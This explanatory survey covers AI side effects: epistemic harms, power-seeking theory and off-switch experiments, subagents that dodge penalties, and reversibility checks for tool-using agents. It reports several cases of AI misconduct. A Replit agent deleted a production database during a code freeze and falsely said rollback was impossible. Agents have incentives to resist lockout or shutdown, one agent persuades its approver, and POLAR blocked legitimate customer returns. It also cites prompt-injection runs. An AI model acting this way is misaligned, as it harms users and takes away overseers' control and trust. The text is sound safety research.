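An agent can leak true information to someone who shouldn't have it, leave people with false beliefs, or leave them with no idea where something is. Klassen and colleagues call all of these *epistemic side effects*, meaning changes to what people or other agents know or believe that the agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify.

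If a belief counts as knowledge only when it is true, an agent can destroy knowledge without communicating with anyone. Suppose it archives the documents in a colleague's folder while she is away. She still believes they are in the folder, but she no longer knows it. The agent can reverse this by restoring the documents before she looks, which makes her belief true again without changing it. If the agent changes her password, she no longer knows how to get into her account, but telling her the new password fixes that.

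True beliefs can do harm too. In one example, Bob thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes there and gets infected.

Their remedy extends an earlier method in which an agent earns a reward for how well others can do after it has finished. When the robot completes its task in state $s$, it receives an extra reward proportional to

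$$\mathbb{E}_{V}\big[V(h, s)\big]$$

Here $V(h,s)$ is the total reward a person can expect from that point on, and $h$ is the history of what the person has observed. The average is over the goals and habits the robot thinks the person might have. The value depends on the history because people act on what they have seen, while the consequences depend on how things really are.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The person can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot's actions, for each of three different rewards given to the robot. In the last column, the robot considers the person but assumes the person can see everything.

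| What the person faces | Extra reward using $h$ | No extra reward | Person assumed to see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs dishes, which may have moved | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| needs utensils, which may have moved | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| needs dishes, but checks only one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| wet floor, with a sign the robot can knock over | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| expired food behind a cupboard door | 0 | 8 | 8 |

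With the full method, the robot put the dishes and utensils back where the person expected them, walked around the sign, and closed the cupboard door. These results show that the idea can work, but the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. An earlier version of the paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that a robot could instead simulate people with many possible goals. To do this, the robot would need to know what a person can observe.

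In the last row of the table, the robot protects the person by hiding the food, when it could have left a note saying that the food has expired. The extra reward is highest for whatever belief leads to the best outcome, so it could also reward a convenient lie. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs. They list as open problems how to represent beliefs explicitly, how to model how real people update them, and how to decide which effects are bad when many people want different things.

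### Why a correction may not work

The obvious way to undo a false belief is to correct it. This works perfectly for an ideal reader. Suppose the agent tells the owner that her backup has failed, then says that it had read the wrong log. If the second message shows that the first was worthless as evidence, she should return to exactly the view she held before.

People often keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction came with another explanation, such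 as evidence of arson.

The effects of AI persuasion can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. When they contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the initial change in opinion remained. Most of it had faded without any correction, so a changed opinion isn't permanent in the way a leaked secret can be. But an agent can't make the change fade on request, and people may vote or sign a contract in the meantime. The researchers also found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, so the most persuasive messages may need the most correction.

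An ideal observer never forgets a leaked secret and fully accepts a correction, whereas a real person may forget the secret and keep believing the error. A cautious verifier should therefore assume an ideal observer when judging whether a leak can be undone, and real people, on whom corrections only partly work, when judging whether a false belief can be.

A correction also has to reach everyone who saw the original. If the agent sent a false report to 20 people and each of them reads the correction with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is only

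$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

and that leaves out anyone to whom they forwarded the report.

### Rules that still allow speech

Disclosures can't be reliably reversed, so a workable specification has to control them beforehand. It can do this by attaching a list of permitted recipients to each kind of information. For example, the owner may learn anything about her documents, while the contractor may learn only that a job is complete. The verifier then checks noninterference for everybody who isn't on the list. The list has to cover the agent too, because reading information discloses it to the reader. In the Medicare case, the agent was the unauthorised recipient. The rule's main weakness is that a permitted recipient can pass the information on.

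A *leakage budget* suits systems that have to answer outsiders. Suppose the outsider's average chance of guessing the password may not exceed 0.10. A login page that says whether one guess is right raises it from 0.05 to exactly 0.10, because the outsider is either certain or left with 19 words:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times \tfrac{1}{19} = 0.10$$

A second answer would raise it to 0.15, so the budget allows one. Restoring files doesn't refill this budget, but changing the password does.

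A verifier can enforce such a budget without analysing the agent. If everything the outsider sees is one of $n$ possible messages, the chance of a correct guess is at most $n$ times what it was before, whatever the agent tries to reveal. An agent that can send only "done" or "failed" can at most double the chance of a correct guess, as long as the timing of the message is fixed. This bound is useless for a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a patient has a disease, because doubling a chance of 0.5 gives certainty.

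*Approval before disclosure* leaves the decision to a person, which makes sense for information that nobody can replace. But it is slow, since checking 200 messages a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. A tired reviewer may also miss what a reader could infer from a harmless-looking sentence. And because the agent writes the request for approval, it may persuade the reviewer to approve it.

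For most systems, the best default is a list of permitted recipients, with a disclosure budget where outsiders need answers and required approval for secrets that can't be changed. None of these rules stops an agent from misleading a permitted recipient. A specification can also require the agent to send every recipient a correction within a stated time after discovering an error, preferably with the true explanation. A verifier can prove that the agent will send the correction, but any proof that the correction undoes the false belief depends on a model of how the reader responds.

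## Does a system that keeps options open also seek power?

Return probability, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) usually measure what the *agent* can still reach or achieve. An agent can therefore stay within a limit on lost options by gaining control for itself, even if nobody wants it to have that control.

In the archive example, one backup gives a return probability of 0.98 after archiving, so a limit of 0.99 forbids archiving. Suppose the agent can get into a second server and put an independent copy there. It then loses the documents only if both restorations fail, so the return probability is

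$$1 - 0.02^2 = 0.9996$$

and archiving is allowed. If the task rewards archiving, the agent now has a reason to get into the second server. With a limit of 0.9999 it would need a third.

The agent also has a reason to stay there. Suppose the owner has a 0.05 probability of locking the agent out of both servers before it restores anything. The return probability falls to $0.95 \times 0.9996 \approx 0.950$, and archiving is forbidden again unless the agent gets the chance of a lockout below about 1%. People wanted the limit so they could correct mistakes, but it gives the agent a reason to stop the owner from taking back control.

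### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average.

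Suppose each state of the archive has a random reward between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, so that only the state where the agent ends up matters. POWER is then 2/3 in H (documents in place) and 1/2 in X (nothing left), as in the earlier calculation for random goals. In C (one backup) it is 0.663, because the agent sometimes fails to return to H.

### What most goals have in common

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a particular sense of the word. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy, with the states renamed, of those after another action. Take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. The action with more options is at least as good as the other under at least half of these reassignments.

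The proof matches each state in the smaller set with a counterpart in the larger one. For every reassignment of rewards under which the smaller set offers the better future, swapping the rewards of matched states produces one that favours the larger set.

The version that holds for every discount rate requires an exact copy of the smaller set, which few environments contain, and the agent must have no other route into either set. A second version covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. It compares only the states or cycles where an agent can remain, so it applies to many more environments, including many in which people can shut the agent down.

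Suppose people can switch off the archive agent, and "off" is a fourth state it can never leave. If the three states where the agent can end up (H, X and off) have different rewards, off is best in only a third of the ways to reassign those rewards among them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other two-thirds. That share can be much larger if the agent can end up in more states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in a small example, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

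Turner and colleagues suggest that, by the same reasoning, an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. An agent that leaves the vase intact to keep its options open therefore has the same reason to avoid being switched off.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal, though. In one of the paper's examples, one action keeps three final states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

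### Do these results apply to trained systems?

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partially observable, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies in one chapter.

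Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about real agents from this kind of theorem. One of his objections is that the count depends on how the environment is built. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so designers could solve the problem by offering it. If a sophisticated agent would treat the Dreamland states as much the same, counting states is also a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown. The archive example has the same weakness, since dividing X into eight states, as before, would make "most" goals favour deleting everything.

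He also objects that reassigning rewards doesn't describe how training goes wrong. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it wasn't luck that kept those two values from being swapped. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

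Thorstad points out that POWER is compatible with any goal, including saving whales, and that an agent may value it without being willing to do anything to get it. Money is useful for most of what people want, but many wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

These are good objections to forecasts about arbitrary trained systems. They matter less for a specification that counts the agent's options, because then the designers create the incentive. If the archive agent wants to archive, it needs the second server to meet the 0.99 limit, whatever else it wants.

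### When the objective arrives later

An agent can also have a legitimate reason to seek POWER. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) ask how an assistant should act before it learns its true reward function. At first it knows only a distribution $D$ over the possible reward functions. At some time $t$, a human tells it which one is correct, and from then on it follows the best policy for that reward.

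Let $\bar R$ be the average of the possible reward functions. They prove that the expected value of following policy $\pi$ until time $t$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\bar R(s_i)\big]\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\pi}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_D(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

The first term is the reward the assistant expects while it is still guessing. The second is its ability to pursue whatever objective it learns. The proof splits the total reward at time $t$ and rewrites the later part using the definition of POWER.

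In the archive, suppose the owner wants either the documents in place (a reward of 1 for each step in H), with probability 0.3, or an empty disk (1 for each step in X), with probability 0.7. She will say which after one step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent starts in H, waiting scores

$$0.057 + 0.810 = 0.867$$

and deleting scores

$$0.093 + 0.567 = 0.660$$

Deleting has the higher expected reward, but waiting has enough extra POWER to make up the difference. The agent should delete the documents immediately only if the probability that she wants them is below 1/11. If she were never going to tell the agent, it should delete them whenever that probability is below 1/2.

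A second theorem covers the case where the human reveals the objective with the same probability $p$ at every step. The best policy then maximises an ordinary reward for each state,

$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The problem is therefore a standard MDP, which a computer can solve efficiently, whereas problems with hidden information are PSPACE-hard in general. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is approximately a special case, in which each possible objective is to reach one particular state.

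Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested the idea in two gridworlds. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal, and in the other it could bump into a person. They compared an AUP agent, which had 20 random auxiliary goals, with an agent trained only to reach the goal. After ten steps, they changed the objective to one that neither agent had seen. Each agent's score was the reward its first ten steps earned under the new objective, plus the most it could still collect afterwards.

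| New objective | Result for the AUP agent | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions | share of cases with a higher score | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random reward functions | average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| reach the goal without the side effect | advantage | 472 | 495 |
| the exact opposite | advantage | −2 | −20 |

The researchers say the two large advantages are unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass these cases. The small losses in the last row are more informative because they show that the AUP agent could still do almost as well at the opposite of what its designers wanted. The researchers don't know why random objectives gave such a weak result in the world with the person. They also tried a penalty that counted gains in attainable value against losses, so that losing options could earn a bonus. It produced the same behaviour, so these two worlds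 provide little evidence about which form of the penalty is right.

The theorem assumes that the human's message arrives whatever the agent does. POWER is then harmless, because the agent will use it for the objective the human reveals. The researchers warn that this can fail if people share an environment with the agent. An agent that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it so it can keep pursuing its present objective, or may move too far away for them to reach it easily.

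### The off-switch experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether side-effect penalties make an agent interfere with its shutdown. In their test, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. The table shows which agents disabled it.

| Penalty | Starting state as baseline | Inaction as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| unreachability | no | no |
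| relative reachability, losses only | no | **yes** |
| relative reachability, gains too | no | no |
| attainable utility, losses only | no | **yes** |
| attainable utility, gains too | no | no |

The inaction baseline here is an agent that people have switched off. Compared with that baseline, disabling the switch counts only as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone does not apply. When the baseline was the starting state, all the agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

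The result depends on how the environment represents shutdown. In another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues, penalising gains did not make the same difference. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a penalty on gains can hinder improvements that people want.

Nayebi's work may give a more general reason to protect the switch separately. He presents a proof that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy five standard conditions for accepting correction across a class of environments. In those environments, the agent can shut down, it can tamper with its reward, and some catastrophic states earn positive reward. He uses a separate term for the switch, which penalises any change in the predicted probability that the switch works.

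### Subagents

Stuart Armstrong objected to penalties on gaining ability, and Naiff and Goel summarise his objection. Attainable utility and reachability measure only what the agent itself can do, so they leave out what a program it builds can do on its own. An agent that isn't allowed to hold the password to the second server could write a script that holds it. The script could even keep the agent's measured ability constant by obstructing the agent.

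The subagent objection doesn't apply to penalties on losing ability, because a subagent's abilities don't replace what the agent itself has lost. The objection therefore doesn't affect the minimum values from the worst-loss rule. But the off-switch experiment needed a penalty on gaining ability, which a subagent can bypass.

One reply is that the trick works only under certain conditions. The agent must not control the subagent once it starts to act, since otherwise the subagent's abilities would count as the agent's own, and creating the subagent must not incur a large penalty. Armstrong found these restrictions too loose to stop an agent from gaining power. Another reply, from Nayebi, is to require that subagents obey shutdown commands too. Nayebi claims a bound on the probability of a safety violation for agents that create other agents, provided the agent learns its safety terms and plans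 accurately enough.

A verifier could also treat the abilities of everything the agent has started as the agent's own. The script's access to the second server would then count as a gain in the agent's ability. This works only if the world model identifies which programs the agent started. It could easily omit a nightly backup job that the agent set up last month, or a colleague whom the agent has persuaded to hold the password.

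### Does it help to compare with inaction?

Counting the agent's options relative to inaction might seem to remove its reason to gain more of them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that their assistant's problem can take this form. If $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that inaction would have led to by step $i$, the reward becomes

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing},\gamma)\big] - V^*_R(s_i,\gamma)\Big]$$

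This doesn't change which policy is best, although it looks like a penalty for falling behind the inactive agent. The agent can't affect what would have happened without it, so the value for $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting that constant leaves the reward for gaining POWER exactly as it was.

The comparison changes the agent's incentives only if gains above the baseline aren't rewarded, as in relative reachability. This limits how much the agent can gain by keeping options open. In the archive example, H stays reachable with probability 1 if the agent does nothing. A second copy reduces the loss from 0.02 to 0.0004, so the agent still has some reason to want one, but further copies could reduce the loss by at most another 0.0004. The limit doesn't deter the agent from disabling the off switch, because doing so doesn't count as a loss.

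### Preserving people's options instead

The remaining remedy is to count what people can do and leave the agent's abilities out of the specification. In the archive example, the limit would apply to the *owner's* probability of getting her documents back. A second copy that only the agent can open doesn't help her, so her probability stays at 0.98 and the agent isn't allowed to archive. If the second copy is on a server she controls, her probability is 0.9996 and the agent is allowed to archive. Locking the agent out doesn't change her probability, so the limit no longer gives the agent a reason to resist being locked out.

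*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is one way to measure a person's control. It is the maximum mutual information between the person's actions and the state that follows, or roughly how many different outcomes they can reliably bring about. When outcomes are certain, it is the logarithm of the number of states they can reach. If the owner has the same actions as the agent, her one-step empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in H, a little under 1 bit in C, where she can only restore the documents or wait, and 0 in X.

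In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed assistants that increase a person's empowerment without having to infer what the person wants. Turner and colleagues cite this among several results in which agents were helpful when they maximised human empowerment and adversarial when they minimised it. They also criticise the measure because someone has to choose how many steps ahead to calculate it. In one of their examples, the value depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this problem, and a verifier can compute it for a person as well as for an agent.

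Maximising a person's options can also work against her. If the owner wants to delete her own documents, deleting them would reduce her empowerment from 1.58 bits to 0, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment has a reason to stop her. This is the interference problem again, but here the assistant interferes with the person it is meant to help. A limit that counts only the losses the assistant causes would leave her free to delete the documents.

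The measure also has to reflect what people would actually manage to do. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy picks the winning ticket, but that doesn't give the buyer the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best policy. Suppose the owner has no instructions and only one attempt to find the right restore command among 1,000. The best policy recovers her documents with probability 0.98, but her own chance is about 0.001. An agent could raise her chance to 0.98 by telling her the command.

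### When empowering one person disempowers another

An assistant that preserves its user's options may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this in gridworlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander. It identifies 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment disempowers the bystander. Having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. In one layout, where someone had to pick up a key before entering the goal, this change stopped the assistant from disempowering the bystander but left the user with significantly less empowerment and reward.

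A sum also allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. If an action raises the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 2 bits to 1, the total rises from 3 to 4, and an assistant that maximises the total will take that action. A separate minimum for each person rules this out. For the archive, the verifier would check that every person with documents in the folder keeps at least the agreed probability of getting them back through their own access.

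Such minimums can conflict. If the user needs disk space that a colleague's documents occupy, the assistant may have no way to free it without lowering the colleague's chance of recovery below the minimum. The people involved then have to decide whose option takes priority, and the assistant should leave the documents in place until that decision is made.

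## How is reversibility checked in AI agents that use software tools?

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a production database, which holds an app's live data, with roughly the same effect as "delete" in the archive example. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building the app for about nine days on Replit, a service where people create software by telling an agent what they want. He had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's first-hand account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

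The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but that "the rollback did work" when he tried it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) instead says that he recovered the data manually, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* says that a backup was available. All three reports agree that the data came back. heise online adds that the data was real but belonged to a demo app, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time spent building before the deletion, so heise online's figure may not measure what was still lost after the rollback.

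The agent's claim that the deletion could not be undone was easy to check. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback includes database changes. But the claim could have come true if Lemkin had believed it. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it typically keeps their history for up to seven days. If he had started over and looked for a backup two weeks later, he might not have found one. An operator therefore needs to check with a source other than the agent whether its actions can be undone.

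Vanlightly describes another case from a few days later, in which the Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

### Snapshots, transactions and compensation

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists what its snapshots contain, including the contents of the database and the agent's memory of the project. Restoring one of these snapshots also resets the agent's memory, so anyone investigating a mistake needs a log that the rollback doesn't change. Copying a whole database for every snapshot would be slow, so Neon uses *copy-on-write*, in which the copy shares its data with the original and the system stores only later changes separately.

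A *transaction* groups several changes and holds them back until the system commits them. Before then, the system can discard them without a trace. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses transactions to define reversibility. The runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, treats a write as reversible only if the write passes through the runtime's own transaction buffer. Everything else counts as irreversible, including a write to a remote system that the runtime can't restore. A verifier then only has to check whether a call went through the buffer. This protection ends when the transaction commits, so the buffer has to hold the change until somebody has had a chance to notice a mistake.

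*Compensation* is for effects that have already left the system. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a long job divided into steps that each have a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds that the conference is sold out. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, but the airline keeps £60, so the traveller ends up with £60 less than before.

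Kang and colleagues describe two systems that apply these ideas to agents based on language models. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write compensating actions while it plans the workflow, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026), which repairs faults in cloud services, works in limited transactions, saving a checkpoint before each one and keeping a stack of the actions it has taken. Whether a transaction commits depends on a severity score for the fault. If it doesn't commit, a separate "undo agent" undoes the actions in the stack in reverse order.

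Kang and colleagues object that people can inspect either system's rollback only after the agent has acted. STRATUS also depends on what its severity number measures. If the number counted failing services, STRATUS would commit a transaction that repaired two services but deleted an unmonitored archive, because the number would improve.

### When the user changes the request halfway

An agent may also have to undo correct work because the user wants something else. Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes for this purpose. *Idempotent* actions, in their use of the word, leave the outside world unchanged. *Reversible* ones have an exact inverse, *compensable* ones can be made good at some cost, and *irreversible* ones can't be made good, or only at a prohibitive cost. The *reversibility ratio* of a task is the share of available tools in the first two classes:

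$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{idempotent tools} + \text{reversible tools}}{\text{all tools available for } T}$$

If the archive agent's tools are wait, archive, restore and delete, and only delete counts as irreversible, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that on average at least a share $1-\rho$ of the agent's actions will have costs that no algorithm can avoid. This doesn't follow, because the ratio is a share of the available tools and doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each one. The share of such actions could be anywhere from zero, if the agent never deletes anything, to one, if it deletes a document at every step.

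Their rule for handling a changed request is more useful. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to the point just before it, undoes or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. If recovery only takes more work as the agent goes further back, no other point that removes the conflict takes less work.

The rule was tested in 1,008 runs on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

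| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps thrown away | Thousands of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |
| continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
| know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as restarting and discarded far less work, but it used more computation. The tools were simulated and already labeled by class, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

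### Finding the way back before the action

POLAR, a system Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for a sequence of recovery steps before it allows a tool call. A person first writes a table that lists, for each tool that changes something, which other tool undoes or compensates for it, and how confident the writer is. POLAR also keeps a record of the current state, such as which bookings exist. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches the table for recovery steps and checks any conditions against the record.

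An exact inverse scores the writer's confidence $w$. A compensating action scores

$$w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for what compensation fails to restore, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 the score is 0.81, just above POLAR's limit of 0.80. With a loss of 0.2 it is 0.72, and POLAR refuses the call. Tools whose effects leave the system score 0. Because the table is explicit, an operator can see which entry caused a refusal and correct it.

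Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with six language models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average task reward in only eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones got worse. On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked its attempts to return delivered items 150 times, although customers are entitled to return goods.

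POLAR was compared with a simplified version of SagaLLM's registry of compensating actions, built for the comparison. On the airline tasks, POLAR did better with the four weaker models, and the simplified registry did better with the two stronger ones.

In another test, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of table entry except exact inverses. The airline table has no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. For weak models, the benefit may therefore come from blocking changes in general, and the search for a recovery sequence may add little. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR also never executes the recovery sequence, so its approval means only that the table contains one.

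### Five classes and a registry of tools

In November 2026, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi published *Can You Undo It?*, an attempt to classify real tools. It covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act | 333 |
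| R1, restorable | writing back the recorded earlier state | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known step to an accepted state, at a bounded cost | ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | impossible | never act alone | 115 |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent acting must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state, since a backup can't undo a disclosure. The second condition is easy to overlook. An audit log may record exactly what a setting used to be, but that doesn't help an agent that isn't allowed to change it back.

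MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could translate these marks into their own reversibility classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the translated marks differed from the labels they had assigned. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the agent has to ask before acting. Ten tools that they labeled irreversible were marked read-only. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because MCP has no mark for compensation.

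The registry's labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Disagreement was greatest for the 31 tools labelled R1, where it matters most because an agent may use them without asking. Sufi left one in that class and moved the other 30 into classes that require approval. The review isn't an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed. But Sufi used the registry's own definitions and still agreed with its labels only about half the time, so two companies may well label the same tool differently.

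### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, someone had planted instructions in the data to make the agent do something harmful. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a rule that asks before every write would have done so for 18.

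All 11 additional cases depend on how the system treats calls made after an agent has read data. It classifies any such call that could send data out as R4, including a request for a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18.

In the 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. So the five classes didn't reduce interruptions, which was one of the hopes for them. The replay also can't show how people would have answered, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say their evidence doesn't establish that the system reduces harm in real use.

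### When a perfect restoration erases someone's work

In their most instructive experiments, an agent makes a mistaken edit to a text file, a colleague then edits the same file, and the researchers try to remove only the agent's edit. They compared restoring a snapshot of the whole file, restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since, and using a *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. Each method's result was the same across four variants of the file.

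| Colleague's later edit | Whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| in another paragraph | erases the colleague's work | leaves the file alone | removes only the agent's edit |
| on the same line | erases the colleague's work | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table, the obvious way to undo its creation, returned the database to exactly its initial state but destroyed the colleague's row. Zhai and colleagues give creating a file and then deleting it as an example of an exactly reversible action, but deleting the file also destroys anything somebody else has written in it.

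Git stores the versions of a project as a chain of commits, and the documented way to undo a commit is to move back one step. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, this command removed the colleague's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on the disk. The command also failed with nobody else involved, when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The files came back, but Git's record of the unfinished merge did not.

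Deleting the colleague's row satisfies the strictest definition of reversibility, the return to the exact earlier state. The definition from planning assumes that nothing happens between an action and its reversal except what the agent does. Write $a$ for the agent's edit and $c$ for the colleague's. The file is now in state $c(a(s))$, and a snapshot returns it to $s$, but people want

$$c(s)$$

This is the file as it would be if the agent had done nothing and the colleague had made the same edit, so it is an inaction baseline. It may not exist, for example if the colleague corrected a sentence that the agent wrote. The original file doesn't contain the sentence that $c$ changes, so a person has to decide what to keep.

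Snapshots therefore become less useful with time, even if the backup itself never decays. If colleagues change a shared folder with probability 0.1 in any hour, the chance that restoring a snapshot costs nobody anything is 0.9 after one hour and

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

after ten. For a verifier, a single state called "documents in place" isn't detailed enough. The world model has to record what others have changed since the snapshot, and the acceptable states must include those changes.

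The researchers do this in practice with *guards*. In another SQLite test, the agent changed a value, and the undo command's guard checked that the new value was still there before restoring the old one. The command worked when a colleague had changed a different row, but did nothing when a colleague had changed the same row, so the colleague's value survived. In all these tests, one writer finished before the next began, so they don't show what happens if somebody writes between the guard's check and the restoration.

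Whether an action can be reversed also depends on where the application stores its data. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a rich text editor, the text was lost in all three browsers. No single reversibility class is therefore correct for every use of "close tab".

### What developers require before destructive actions

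OpenAI's Model Spec uses instructions to the model to control side effects. SaaStr's eleven warnings were also instructions, and the agent deleted the database anyway. A verifier can rely on instructions only if it can put an upper limit on how often the agent will disobey them.

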